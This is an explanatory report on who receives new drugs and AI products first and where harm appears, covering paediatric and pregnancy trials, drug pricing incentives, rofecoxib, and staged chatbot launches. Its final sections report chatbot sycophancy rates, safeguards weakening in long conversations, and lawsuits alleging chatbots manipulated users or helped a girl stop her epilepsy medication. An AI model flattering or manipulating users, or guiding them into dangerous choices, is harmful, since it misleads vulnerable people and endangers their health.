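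Testing in children came later and moved down in age. US regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for people aged 16 and over in December 2020, 12 to 15 in May 2021, 5 to 11 in October 2021 and six months to 4 years in June 2022. This order gave researchers time to adjust the dose. Children aged 5 to 11 got a third of the adult dose, and the youngest group got a tenth. Two doses at that lowest strength produced too weak an immune response in children aged 2 to 4, so the companies added a third dose.

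The trials in teenagers were too small to be likely to reveal a rare side effect. In 2021, after millions of young people had been vaccinated, health authorities found that this type of vaccine occasionally causes heart inflammation, most often in young men. In the trial of 12- to 15-year-olds, about 1,100 received the vaccine. If a side effect affects one person in 20,000, a group of that size has only about a 5 percent chance of including even one case. Vaccinating older people first couldn't make up for the small trials, because the side effect is much rarer among them.

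### The wait for children's evidence

Testing a drug in children last protects them while its risks are least known, but they can wait years for evidence about it. US law lets the FDA require companies to study certain new drugs in children. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed 338 required studies of 166 drugs that the agency approved between 2011 and 2023. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had finished 24 percent by the original deadline and 55 percent by the end of that year.

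Drugs were first approved for children an average of 5.7 years after their original approval. That figure understates the typical wait because it leaves out drugs that did not yet have the evidence. Only 64 of the 117 drugs with studies due had any new information about children on their labels.

Findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took even longer to reach the label, an average of 8.3 years for the seven drugs involved. The sample is small, but the delay is worrying because doctors could meanwhile prescribe these drugs to children off-label (outside their approved use).

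Children would have waited years even if every company had met its deadline, because companies and the FDA scheduled the studies to take 5.6 years on average. Extensions and replacement studies added an average of 2.9 years to the deadlines they changed. The FDA can fine companies for late studies in adults, but not for late studies in children. Sometimes the evidence never comes. The agency approved rolapitant, a drug for nausea after chemotherapy, for adults in 2015 and asked for two studies in children, but dropped the requirement in 2020.

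The youngest patients often wait longest for new drugs. *Expedited research and approval of medicines for drug-resistant bacterial infections in children* (2026) reports that new injectable antibiotics took up to 7.5 years to go from US approval for adults to approval for children, and that researchers usually study newborns after older children. It argues that regulators ask for unnecessary trials of relatively safe types of antibiotic when they already have good data from adults or older children. Using those data would shorten the wait, but this works only if younger children's bodies handle the drug predictably.

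### Pregnancy and the argument against exclusion

Drug trials often exclude pregnant women even from the later stages of the sequence. *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety* reports that 4 percent of trials worldwide over a decade allowed them to take part. Yet 79 percent of the women in one online survey had taken at least one medicine while pregnant. Fewer than a fifth of the labels for new US drugs from the 2010s included human data on pregnancy and breastfeeding.

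Pregnant women are usually excluded from trials even in emergencies. *The inclusion of pregnant women in research during disease outbreaks globally* (2025) reports that reviews of trial registries during outbreaks found that between 52 and 98 percent of studies excluded them. Nearly all the trials of treatments and vaccines during West Africa's Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 excluded them.

Some exclusions are reasonable. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) examined 75 trials, 57 of which excluded pregnant women. When its figures for Covid and other trials are added together, the exclusion was strongly justified in 19 trials, potentially justified in 19 and poorly justified in 19.

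Critics argue that exclusion moves the risk from trials, where researchers watch for harm, into ordinary care, where often nobody does. Pregnant women still fall ill, and their doctors must either prescribe a drug without good evidence or withhold one that might help. *Do pregnant people have opportunities to participate in clinical trials* (2025), a survey of people running publicly funded British trials, concludes that exclusion sometimes protects individuals at first but later causes harm across the population.

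The case for including pregnant women in drug trials depends heavily on how many would take the drug anyway. Suppose a drug raises the share of babies with serious birth defects from 3 to 8 percent. A trial that gave it to 300 pregnant women and compared them with 300 others would lead to about 15 additional affected babies and have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the problem. If researchers excluded pregnant women and 10,000 of them then took the drug in ordinary care before anyone noticed, about 500 additional babies would be affected. But if warnings kept the number of users below 300, exclusion would do less harm than the trial.

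Thalidomide, a sedative, injured around 10,000 babies in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The disaster made companies and regulators wary of giving new drugs to pregnant women. But the injuries happened in ordinary use, after companies had sold the drug without properly studying its effects in pregnancy.

One reply to the critics is that responsibility and consent matter as well as numbers. Researchers who give a pregnant woman an experimental drug are responsible for the result in a way that they aren't when she takes it later on her doctor's advice, and the fetus can't consent. This is a good reason to keep pregnant women out of the first trials in people, especially when they have nothing to gain. It is less convincing when a woman is seriously ill and must choose between an uncertain drug and no treatment.

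Another reply is that researchers can study women who take the drug after approval. This avoids exposing anyone for research and can cover far more people than a trial. However, women who take a drug often differ from those who don't, most obviously in having the disease it treats, so it is hard to tell whether the drug or the disease caused a bad outcome.

Legal risk may explain some exclusions better than either reply does. *Gender Diversity of Research Teams and Clinical Trial Enrollment* (2025) lists legal risk, past restrictions and regulatory burdens among the reasons investigators exclude pregnant patients even when doing so is inappropriate. A company can expect blame for an injury in its own trial, but probably much less for an injury in ordinary care, and less still for an illness a woman left untreated. This resembles the gap between private and social damages in Acemoglu and Lensman's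 model, except that here the gap makes firms too reluctant to include a group in testing.

Many critics don't object to keeping pregnant women out of the earliest trials, but want them included in later ones, once researchers have results from animals and other adults. McGonigle and colleagues point out that families and doctors may be reluctant to join a randomised trial in children when they can already get the drug outside it. Evidence from children may therefore become harder to gather the longer researchers wait after approval.

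## Drugs on the market: how price and patent rules change which patients come first

Once a regulator approves a drug for one disease, the company and doctors largely decide who gets it next. The company chooses which other diseases to study, and doctors may prescribe the drug off-label to groups of patients nobody has studied. Governments sometimes change how much a company can earn, for example by rewarding work on rare diseases or cutting prices. Researchers can use these changes to estimate how much the order in which patients get the drug depends on profit.

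### How a company chooses the first disease

Many drugs can treat several diseases, or several stages of one disease. *Launch sequencing of pharmaceuticals with multiple therapeutic indications* (Mills, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between price and market size. A company may begin with a rare disease, where insurers can afford a high price because there are few patients, and then try to keep that price in larger markets. Companies developing cancer drugs also have reason to begin with patients whose other treatments have failed, because trials in these patients can be shorter and each year saved adds a year of sales before the patent expires.

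Most countries set one price for a drug, whatever it treats, which can discourage a company from adding a less valuable use. Suppose a drug is worth p₁ to each of n₁ patients with the first disease and a smaller amount, p₂, to each of n₂ patients with the second. If the company must charge everyone p₂ once it adds the second disease, adding it raises revenue only if

p₂ × (n₁ + n₂) > p₁ × n₁

In an invented example, a company sells a drug to 5,000 patients at $100,000 each and earns $500 million a year. Adding 5,000 patients for whom the drug is worth $40,000 would mean charging everyone that lower price. Revenue would fall to $400 million, so the company would leave them out. Adding 20,000 such patients instead would raise revenue to $1 billion. Risk to patients affects this calculation only if it changes what insurers will pay or what the company expects to owe for injuries.

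### First and later uses of the same cancer drugs

Mills and colleagues compared 32 first indications with 86 later ones for 31 drugs, all of which had at least one use in cancer.

| Share of approvals or assessments | First indications | Later indications |
|---|---|---|
| For a rare disease | 46% | 23% |
| Main trial had no control group | 35% | 20% |
| Lowest score for clinical benefit | 48% | 35% |
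| High score for clinical benefit | 32% | 31% |
| Added benefit, according to Germany's agency | 86% | 45% |

The last row seems to contradict the two above it because they measure different things. The benefit scores come from a European cancer doctors' scale that grades the benefit shown in a trial, and a trial without a control group can't show much. The German agency assesses whether a drug improves on existing treatment, which is easier to show when patients have no good alternative. German law also presumes that a drug for a rare disease has added benefit until its sales pass a threshold, so the 86 percent partly reflects how many first indications were for rare diseases.

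The table counts each regulator's approval separately, except in the last row. One use of a drug can appear up to four times, so the study has fewer independent pieces of evidence than counted approvals.

Later indications also tend to get lower ratings outside cancer. Among drugs with several indications that US regulators approved between 2011 and 2020, the second indication was 36 percent less likely than the first to get a high rating from the French or German agency. Later approvals are also often based on fewer trials. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies* reports that at least two main trials supported 44 percent of original approvals but 16 percent of later ones.

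After a cancer drug is first approved, its later approvals are often for people who are less ill. Watts (2025) cites a study of 184 cancer drugs in which nearly 60 percent of later approvals were for earlier stages of disease. Watts was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes price controls. That order of approvals fits the medical case for starting with late-stage patients, but none of these studies compared how much harm the drugs did in each group.

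### Rewards for rare diseases

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 made drugs for rare diseases more profitable. It now covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, and gives a company seven years of exclusive rights to sell its drug for such a disease. The Act's tax credit for clinical trials was originally half their cost, but *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration* (2025) puts it at 25 percent.

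In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) tracked new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. The Act led to a lasting rise in new trials for the more common of these diseases, but only a one-time increase in the number of drugs in development for the rarest.

Yin's explanation is that a tax credit reduces costs but doesn't increase revenue. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and the credit covers half. A drug that would earn $80 million goes from a loss of $20 million to a profit of $30 million. A drug that would earn $10 million would still lose $40 million, so its patients keep waiting.

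The Act also changed what counted as a rare disease. In an earlier working paper, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006), Yin found that companies developed drugs for "new" rare diseases created by subdividing familiar ones. A company that starts with a rare disease may therefore only be targeting a narrowly defined part of a large market.

Yin's comparison is reasonably good evidence that the Act mattered, because the response varied with market size, as economics would predict. But biology was also advancing quickly in the 1980s, and those advances may have led to more promising drugs for the better-known rare diseases.

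### Rewards and requirements for studies in children

Since 1997, US companies that complete studies of a drug in children at the FDA's request have been able to get six more months of market protection. The extension also covers sales to adults, so its value depends little on how much children need the drug. *Examining Firm Responses to Innovation Policy*, an analysis of drugs approved between 1990 and 2007, reports that total sales mainly reflect adult use and correlate little with how common the disease is in children.

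*Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) covers 54 drugs that received the six-month extension between 2007 and 2012. Companies spent $4.9 billion, or about $91 million per drug, on 141 trials with 20,240 children, and the reward was far larger. A drug with US sales of $2 billion a year would bring in about $1 billion during the extension, while one with sales of $50 million would bring in $25 million and lose money if its studies cost the average amount. A company following the reward would study its best-selling adult drugs in children first.

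These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the studies would have happened without the reward. Some may have been compulsory, because the FDA has been able to require studies in children since 2003. The National Academies' *Policy Framework for BPCA and PREA* describes the reward and the requirement as parts of one system. A company can sometimes earn the reward for a study it had to do anyway, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The requirement at least doesn't depend on adult sales, but McGonigle and colleagues found that many required studies finish late.

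### Medicare's price clock

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare, the US government's insurer for older people, negotiate the prices of some top-selling drugs. Medicare can select a small-molecule drug, usually a pill, for negotiation seven years after its first approval, and the lower price applies from year nine. For biologics, which are made using living cells, the waiting periods are 11 and 13 years. Under the original law, these periods began with the first approval for any disease, so a company that launched a drug early for a small group of patients had less time to sell it at full price to everyone else.

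In July 2025 Congress extended the exemption for drugs that treat a single rare disease to drugs that treat several rare diseases but no common ones. It also delayed the start of the clock for such a drug until regulators approve it for a common disease. Both changes apply to prices from 2028.

An invented example shows why this matters for which patients get a drug first. A pill is ready for a rare cancer now and will be ready for a common one in five years. Sales would be $200 million a year for the rare cancer and $1 billion for the common one. The patent has 14 years left, and price negotiation would halve revenue.

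| Total revenue before the patent expires | No negotiation | Original 2022 law | After the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch for the rare cancer now, then the common one | $11.8 billion | $8.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Wait and launch for both in five years | $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion |

Under the original law, waiting to launch is more profitable, which delays the drug for people with the rare cancer. Under the amendment, launching early is more profitable. Discounting future revenue by 10 percent a year reduces the advantage of waiting under the original law to about 4 percent. If Medicare patients also accounted for only half of sales, launching early would be more profitable under that law too.

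RA Capital's *Three years in* reports that all but one of the investors or companies it surveyed would now launch a new drug with a larger indication. RA Capital invests in drug companies and opposes the pricing rules, and respondents may not do what they say they would. Studies of what companies have done have reached different conclusions.

The strongest evidence of a decline comes from the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research body that drug companies fund. NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) compares company-funded trials with government-funded trials, which the law should not have affected. After the law passed, company trials of approved drugs fell by 36.6 percent, from 144 a month to 92, but government trials also fell, by 28.3 percent. If company trials had fallen by the same percentage as government trials, there would have been about 103 a month, so the additional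 drop was about 12. In NPC's statistical model, which allows for earlier trends, only the fall in company trials was significant, although the small number of government trials makes a change in them harder to detect.

NPC's method may also exaggerate the fall because it counts only trials of drugs approved by March 2026. A 2016 trial of a drug approved in 2020 counts, but a 2024 trial of a drug that regulators will approve in 2029 does not. The count would therefore fall in recent years even if companies had changed nothing.

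NPC's comparison of cancer pills with cancer biologics partly avoids this problem, because the missing trials affect both. Zheng, Patterson and Campbell (2025), in *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act*, found that trials of pills fell by 45 percent and trials of biologics by 33 percent, which is consistent with pills facing Medicare price negotiation sooner. With ten more months of data, NPC found falls of 41 percent for pills and 36 percent for biologics. The extra drop for pills shrank from 4.5 trials a month to 3.4, but was still statistically significant.

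Independent researchers found less damage. Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act’s prescription drug provisions*, compared large companies that relied more on Medicare revenue in 2019 with those that relied less. If the law discouraged research, research spending in the first group should have fallen relative to the second. It grew more instead, although the difference was statistically significant only for total spending, not for spending as a share of revenue. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports lower drug prices, funded the work. The study's data cover each company's whole research budget, so they can't show whether companies moved money from one disease to another.

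So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University counted the trials that companies started between 2015 and 2024. Kang said on the Health Affairs podcast *A Health Podyssey* that the industry's total stayed stable, because other companies made up for the fewer trials started by companies with drugs in negotiation. NPC objects that counting all trials hides changes in the drugs the law affects first. Kang's result for the companies in negotiation partly supports NPC, but these companies, unlike the rest, have old best-sellers and might have started fewer trials anyway.

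All these findings could be true at once if companies moved research from older drugs to newer ones, which would still affect who gets treatment. In *The Timing and Characteristics of Supplemental Indications for Medicines*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that 24 percent of later indications for small-molecule drugs came at least nine years after the first approval, and 10 percent of those for biologics came after 13 years. Half of these late indications covered children and 39 percent were for rare diseases. The drug company Eli Lilly funded the study and employs two of its authors. The figures describe what companies did before the law, so they identify the patients who might lose most but don't show that any patients have lost anything.

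Lower prices don't always discourage trials. China's government negotiated large price cuts but also brought the drugs into public insurance, which increased sales. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared drug trials with vaccine trials for the same groups of diseases, because the policy did not cover vaccines. The policy led to about 0.56 more drug trials per disease each year.

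NPC's US data end in June 2025, too early to test the rare-disease amendment. The programme is still growing, and in November 2026 Medicare set 2028 prices for 13 more drugs (Gardner, 2026, *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*).

### Rofecoxib

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) reached a huge number of people almost at once. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, short-term pain and period pain. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding, and Merck had designed rofecoxib to avoid this. People at high risk of bleeding therefore had the most to gain, but Merck marketed the drug much more widely. In 2000 it spent about $160 million advertising rofecoxib to US consumers, more than any company spent on any other drug that year.

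Merck's VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or naproxen for about nine months. Rofecoxib reduced serious stomach complications from 1.4 to 0.6 per 100 patients a year. But 20 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. (The published paper left out three of the 20.)

Merck argued that patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen because naproxen protected the heart. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The trial couldn't settle the question because it had no placebo group. The FDA did not add the heart findings to the Vioxx label until April 2002.

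These results imply that, per 1,000 patients a year, rofecoxib prevented about 8 serious stomach complications and was associated with about 6 additional heart attacks. In people with a tenth of the stomach risk and the same heart risk, it would have prevented fewer than one complication, with the same number of additional heart attacks. VIGOR used twice the usual long-term dose, so the figures for ordinary use would differ. But extending use to people with little risk of bleeding reduced the benefit much more than the harm.

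The answer came from APPROVe, Merck's trial of rofecoxib for a different use, preventing colon polyps in 2,586 people who had already had them. This time the comparison group took a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or about 15 and 8 per 1,000 people a year. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

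Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, studied about 1.4 million Californians who had used anti-inflammatory painkillers. They compared drug use among people who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease with drug use among similar people who had not. The odds of these events were 59 percent higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a rival drug of the same type. Using risks from the trials, they estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The Manila Times (2005) reported the upper figure alongside a separate study, which found that many victims may not have needed the drug. The estimate is uncertain because it applies trial results to millions of people with different doses and heart risks.

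In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits. Divided by Graham's estimate of additional cases, that is about $35,000 to $55,000 per case, probably much less than the harm of a serious heart attack. This is a rough example of private damages falling short of social damages, though Merck also lost a great deal in sales and reputation.

In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, a US scientific advisory body, proposed restricting consumer advertising for a drug's first two years on the market. For rofecoxib, the restriction would have lasted until May 2001, a period that included the heavy advertising of 2000 and the publication of the VIGOR trial. Merck could still have promoted the drug to doctors during that time, and advertised it to consumers for more than three years afterward, until the withdrawal. Congress did not include a mandatory delay in its 2007 drug-safety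 law, but it gave the FDA more power to require studies and label changes after approval.

### Safety warnings after approval

Regulators often learn about serious risks after approval. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that 32 percent later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, an official safety communication or a new boxed warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years, but only three drugs left the market for safety reasons.

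Safety events affected 60 percent of psychiatric drugs and 21 percent of drugs for cancer and blood diseases in the same study, Fricker reported for the cancer news site ecancer. Cancer drugs aren't safer in general, but doctors already expect severe side effects from them, and fewer people take them, so rare problems are less likely to come to light. Millions of physically healthy people may take a psychiatric drug for years.

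Other studies give higher figures because they count milder actions. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that 69 percent of rare-disease drugs had some safety change to their labels, but only 14.5 percent had a serious one. Regulators withdrew none of the drugs for safety reasons. They suspended one, the leukaemia drug ponatinib, over dangerous blood clots, then let it return two months later for a narrower group of patients who had more to gain.

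Cancer drugs that reached the market through accelerated approval, which allows earlier sales on preliminary evidence, had a similar record. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) counted safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs, and 9 of those 36 had later received accelerated approval for further uses. The median time from approval to the first safety action was 2.2 years. A company that expands to healthier patients within two years may therefore do so before doctors know about an important risk.

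### Off-label use

Doctors can prescribe a drug off-label without waiting for the company to expand its approved uses. David Radley and colleagues surveyed common drugs prescribed in US doctors' offices in 2001 and estimated that 21 percent of uses were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Off-label use is especially common in children. Wharton, Murphy and colleagues (2014) note in *Impact of pediatric exclusivity on drug labeling and demonstrations of efficacy* that, apart from vaccines and medicines for ear infections, most products prescribed for children have not been studied in children.

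Tewodros Eguale and colleagues followed about 46,000 adults in Quebec whose doctors recorded the reason for each prescription. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the rate of harmful side effects was 44 percent higher with off-label use than with approved use. Off-label use backed by strong evidence had a rate close to that of approved use, while the rate for other off-label use was 54 percent higher than for approved use. Sicker patients may be more likely to get drugs off-label, and the adjustment may not fully correct for this. Still, the difference between the two kinds of off-label use suggests that the strength of the evidence matters more than whether the use is approved.

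Because of off-label use, a drug doesn't always reach new groups of patients in the order that regulators approve its uses. Companies sometimes encourage off-label use. In 2011, Merck agreed to plead guilty to promoting rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use in 2002.

### Why some drugs start with small groups and others with large ones

Many cancer drugs were approved first for small groups of very ill patients. Companies had commercial reasons to start there, because insurers would pay a high price per patient, regulators would accept a short trial, and treatments for rare diseases earned extra rewards. But profit may not have been the main reason. Many cancer drugs are toxic, which is a medical reason to start with very ill patients, and comparing first approvals with later ones can't separate the medical reason from the commercial ones.

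Studies of rule changes give better evidence, because the rules changed for reasons unrelated to any one drug. They are most convincing when companies respond more to larger incentives, as in Yin's work on rare diseases and, to a lesser extent, the comparison of pills with biologics. But they measure trials, spending and approvals rather than injuries, so they can show that money changed companies' plans, not whether patients were safer as a result.

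Rofecoxib quickly reached a large and mostly healthier population because it treated common complaints and competed with cheap painkillers. People at high risk of stomach bleeding were a much smaller market, and Merck could reach everyone else through advertising and an approval that already covered them. Incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases or children would not have changed Merck's choice to sell to the broader market. A narrower first approval might have, if doctors had prescribed the drug only for the approved uses.

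## AI products: who got them first, and where harm appeared

Drug companies choose a first disease and robotaxi companies choose a first city, but OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public for every use at once, on 30 November 2022. That day, people could ask it to fix their code, explain their homework, interpret a symptom or talk about a breakup. OpenAI didn't ask users what they wanted it for or check their age. ChatGPT therefore has no expansion order to compare with a risk order.

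*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorts the product's messages into 24 topics. All 276 pairs of topics tie, so Kendall's tau is 0 only because there is nothing to rank.

Use grew at different speeds across topics. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, reported that work messages grew 3.4-fold in the year from June 2024, while other messages grew eightfold. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from nearly 12 percent of messages to 5 percent. But total messages grew nearly sixfold, so technical help still more than doubled while personal use grew faster. Use was growing in safer and riskier settings at the same time, and nobody decided between stages whether to continue.

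### Launches that did have an order

Developers have staged some AI products, mostly by payment, country or age. The table lists some of the main launches.

| Launch | Product and use | First users | Where | Ages | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI: talking to invented characters, including companions | Anyone | Worldwide | 13 and over (16 in the EU), on the user's word | Everyone at once |
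| November 2022 | ChatGPT: any use | Anyone, free | All countries OpenAI served | No age check | Everyone at once |
| February 2023 | Snapchat's My AI: a chatbot inside a social app | Paying subscribers, then everyone in April | Worldwide | 13 and over | Paying users first |
| March 2023 | Google's Bard, now Gemini: any use | People on a waiting list | United States and United Kingdom | Adults, then teenagers in November 2023 and younger children in 2025 | Two countries and adults first |
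| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator: an agent that acts on websites for the user | Subscribers paying $200 a month | United States | ChatGPT's usual limits | Paying users and one country first |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT Health: answers based on the user's own health data | A small group from a waiting list | Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom | Adults only for medical records | Selected users first |
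| July 2026 | Health in ChatGPT: the same, across all conversations | Free and paying users | United States | 18 and over | One country first |

Google's rollout by age resembles the order vaccine makers followed with children. If younger users are more vulnerable, this order matches the order of risk, although three age groups in random order would match by chance one time in six. Google also had a legal reason for the order, because US law requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13.

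Charging for early access can protect children by accident. Few 14-year-olds can pay $200 a month, so an agent released first to subscribers at that price reaches mostly adults. It also reaches fewer people, which limits the damage from undiscovered faults. But Snapchat's paid stage lasted only about seven weeks, and many of its subscribers are teenagers.

OpenAI was more cautious with agents than it had been with its chatbot. It began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT, on 1 October 2026, about 20 months after Operator. An agent that can send a message or buy something may do harm before the user notices, while a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if someone follows it. That is a safety reason for the slower rollout, but agents also cost much more to run, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to start with paying users.

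OpenAI released its health product in the most careful stages, but these covered a small part of the risk because people could already ask ordinary ChatGPT about health. In January 2026, OpenAI expected to open the product to all users on the web and iPhones "in the coming weeks". It opened 28 weeks later, and only to adults in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Meanwhile, the number of people asking ordinary ChatGPT about health each week rose from 230 million to 300 million.

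Early testers held more than 70 percent of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, often because a health question came up while they were discussing something else, such as a recipe. OpenAI responded by removing much of the boundary. In January, information from the health space could not reach a user's other chats. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected records in any conversation, and by default it asks permission each time. The trial showed OpenAI where people ask health questions, but it phased in only access to medical records, because medical advice had already been available to everyone for three years.

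Other specialised products also appeared after people were already using the general model for the same purposes. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) describes a pattern of building products for particular fields on top of the general model, including a study mode that OpenAI launched in July 2025. Students had been using ChatGPT for 32 months by then. A drug company tests a use before selling the drug for it, whereas OpenAI could see which uses were popular and then design products for them. The closest equivalent in medicine is off-label prescribing, though that requires a doctor's agreement.

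### What people ask chatbots about

Sensitive uses seem to make up a small share of ChatGPT messages but still a large number. Deming reported that tutoring and teaching accounted for 10.2 percent of messages, programming for 4.2 percent, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9 percent. He also put learning-related messages at more than 260 million a day, which implies about 2.5 billion messages a day in total, including nearly 50 million about relationships and personal reflection.

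A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology, found that about one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships, Gizmodo reported. It also found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion at least once. These figures and the ChatGPT study's shares could both be right, because the survey counted people and the study counted messages. A girl who sends a chatbot 100 messages a week, two of them about a fight with a friend, would be among the one in three, but only 2 percent of her messages would be on that topic.

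The ChatGPT study also left out the people of most concern here. According to DeepLearning.AI's *What ChatGPT Users Want*, its 1.58 million messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans, so it has no evidence about minors or people who used companion apps instead.

Studies of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, have the same gap because Claude's consumer app is only for adults. An earlier Anthropic study classed 2.9 percent of conversations as emotional and fewer than 0.5 percent as companionship or roleplay. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covered a broader category, conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. It started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. Roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, were requests for guidance.

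| Subject | Share of guidance requests | Share of all conversations studied |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 1.6% |
| Career | 26% | 1.5% |
| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 0.6% |

The last column is calculated from Anthropic's figures. It understates how often people use Claude for health, because the researchers excluded purely informational questions. Some of the requests were high-stakes, such as questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt.

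Anthropic also measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. A product released in two settings on the same day can be much less reliable in one than in the other. Anthropic learned this from deployment, through conversations in which users had already received sycophantic advice. It used the results to train later models, and in a deliberately difficult test, Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy in relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6.

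A Stanford study of Claude gives a higher estimate of how much is at stake. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reported that, among conversations with a task someone could act on, 56 percent were consequential or high-stakes, including 12 percent that were high-stakes. For legal and financial guidance, nearly a quarter were high-stakes. These ratings describe what could go wrong and don't show how often it did.

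The Stanford researchers saw only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Claude read about 250,000 conversations for them and answered questions they had written. Anthropic staff checked the results first, and redacted or removed descriptions covering about 4 percent of Stanford's conversations. The company also warned that the tool sometimes overstates safety problems, and that it will find fault with a good conversation if the question requires it to. This arrangement is better than a company studying itself, because the researchers were free to publish results that embarrassed Anthropic. But outsiders still can't take a random sample of conversations and check whether "high-stakes" means what it seems to mean.

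### Conversations about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of the people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the first two percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The groups overlap, so adding these figures would count some people twice.

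OpenAI acknowledged that small detection errors have a large effect on estimates of such rare events. If 0.10 percent of users were planning suicide, a detector that caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 other users would flag 0.15 percent of all users. Nearly half of those flagged would not have been planning suicide. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate if people hide their intentions or express them indirectly.

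OpenAI estimated that a model update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. It did not publish the rate before the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many remained. If ChatGPT had been responding badly to one in ten of the people it flagged each week, the update would have reduced that group from 120,000 people to 42,000.

On difficult cases that OpenAI chose because earlier models tended to fail on them, 91 percent of the new model's responses met the company's standard, up from 77 percent. The new model's 9 percent failure rate therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

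These problems would have been hard to find in a short trial. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations. A trial in which people asked a few questions each would have missed this, much as a 48-hour wait in a drug trial misses a reaction on the seventh day. By October OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable on a new test of difficult long conversations, which it had needed real conversations to build.

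### Exposure first, protection later

The first widely reported lawsuit over a teenager's death involved a companion app, Character.AI. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with one of its characters, and his mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide. On 6 November, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to the Japanese incident list Remember Who Did What. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

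The cases multiplied in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covered a suit by a mother who blamed the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. By December, a Lebanese father's suit over his 15-year-old son's suicide was one of 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of the suits concern medical advice. In one, parents allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter cut her epilepsy medication from 400 milligrams a day to nothing before she died. No court has tested the claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

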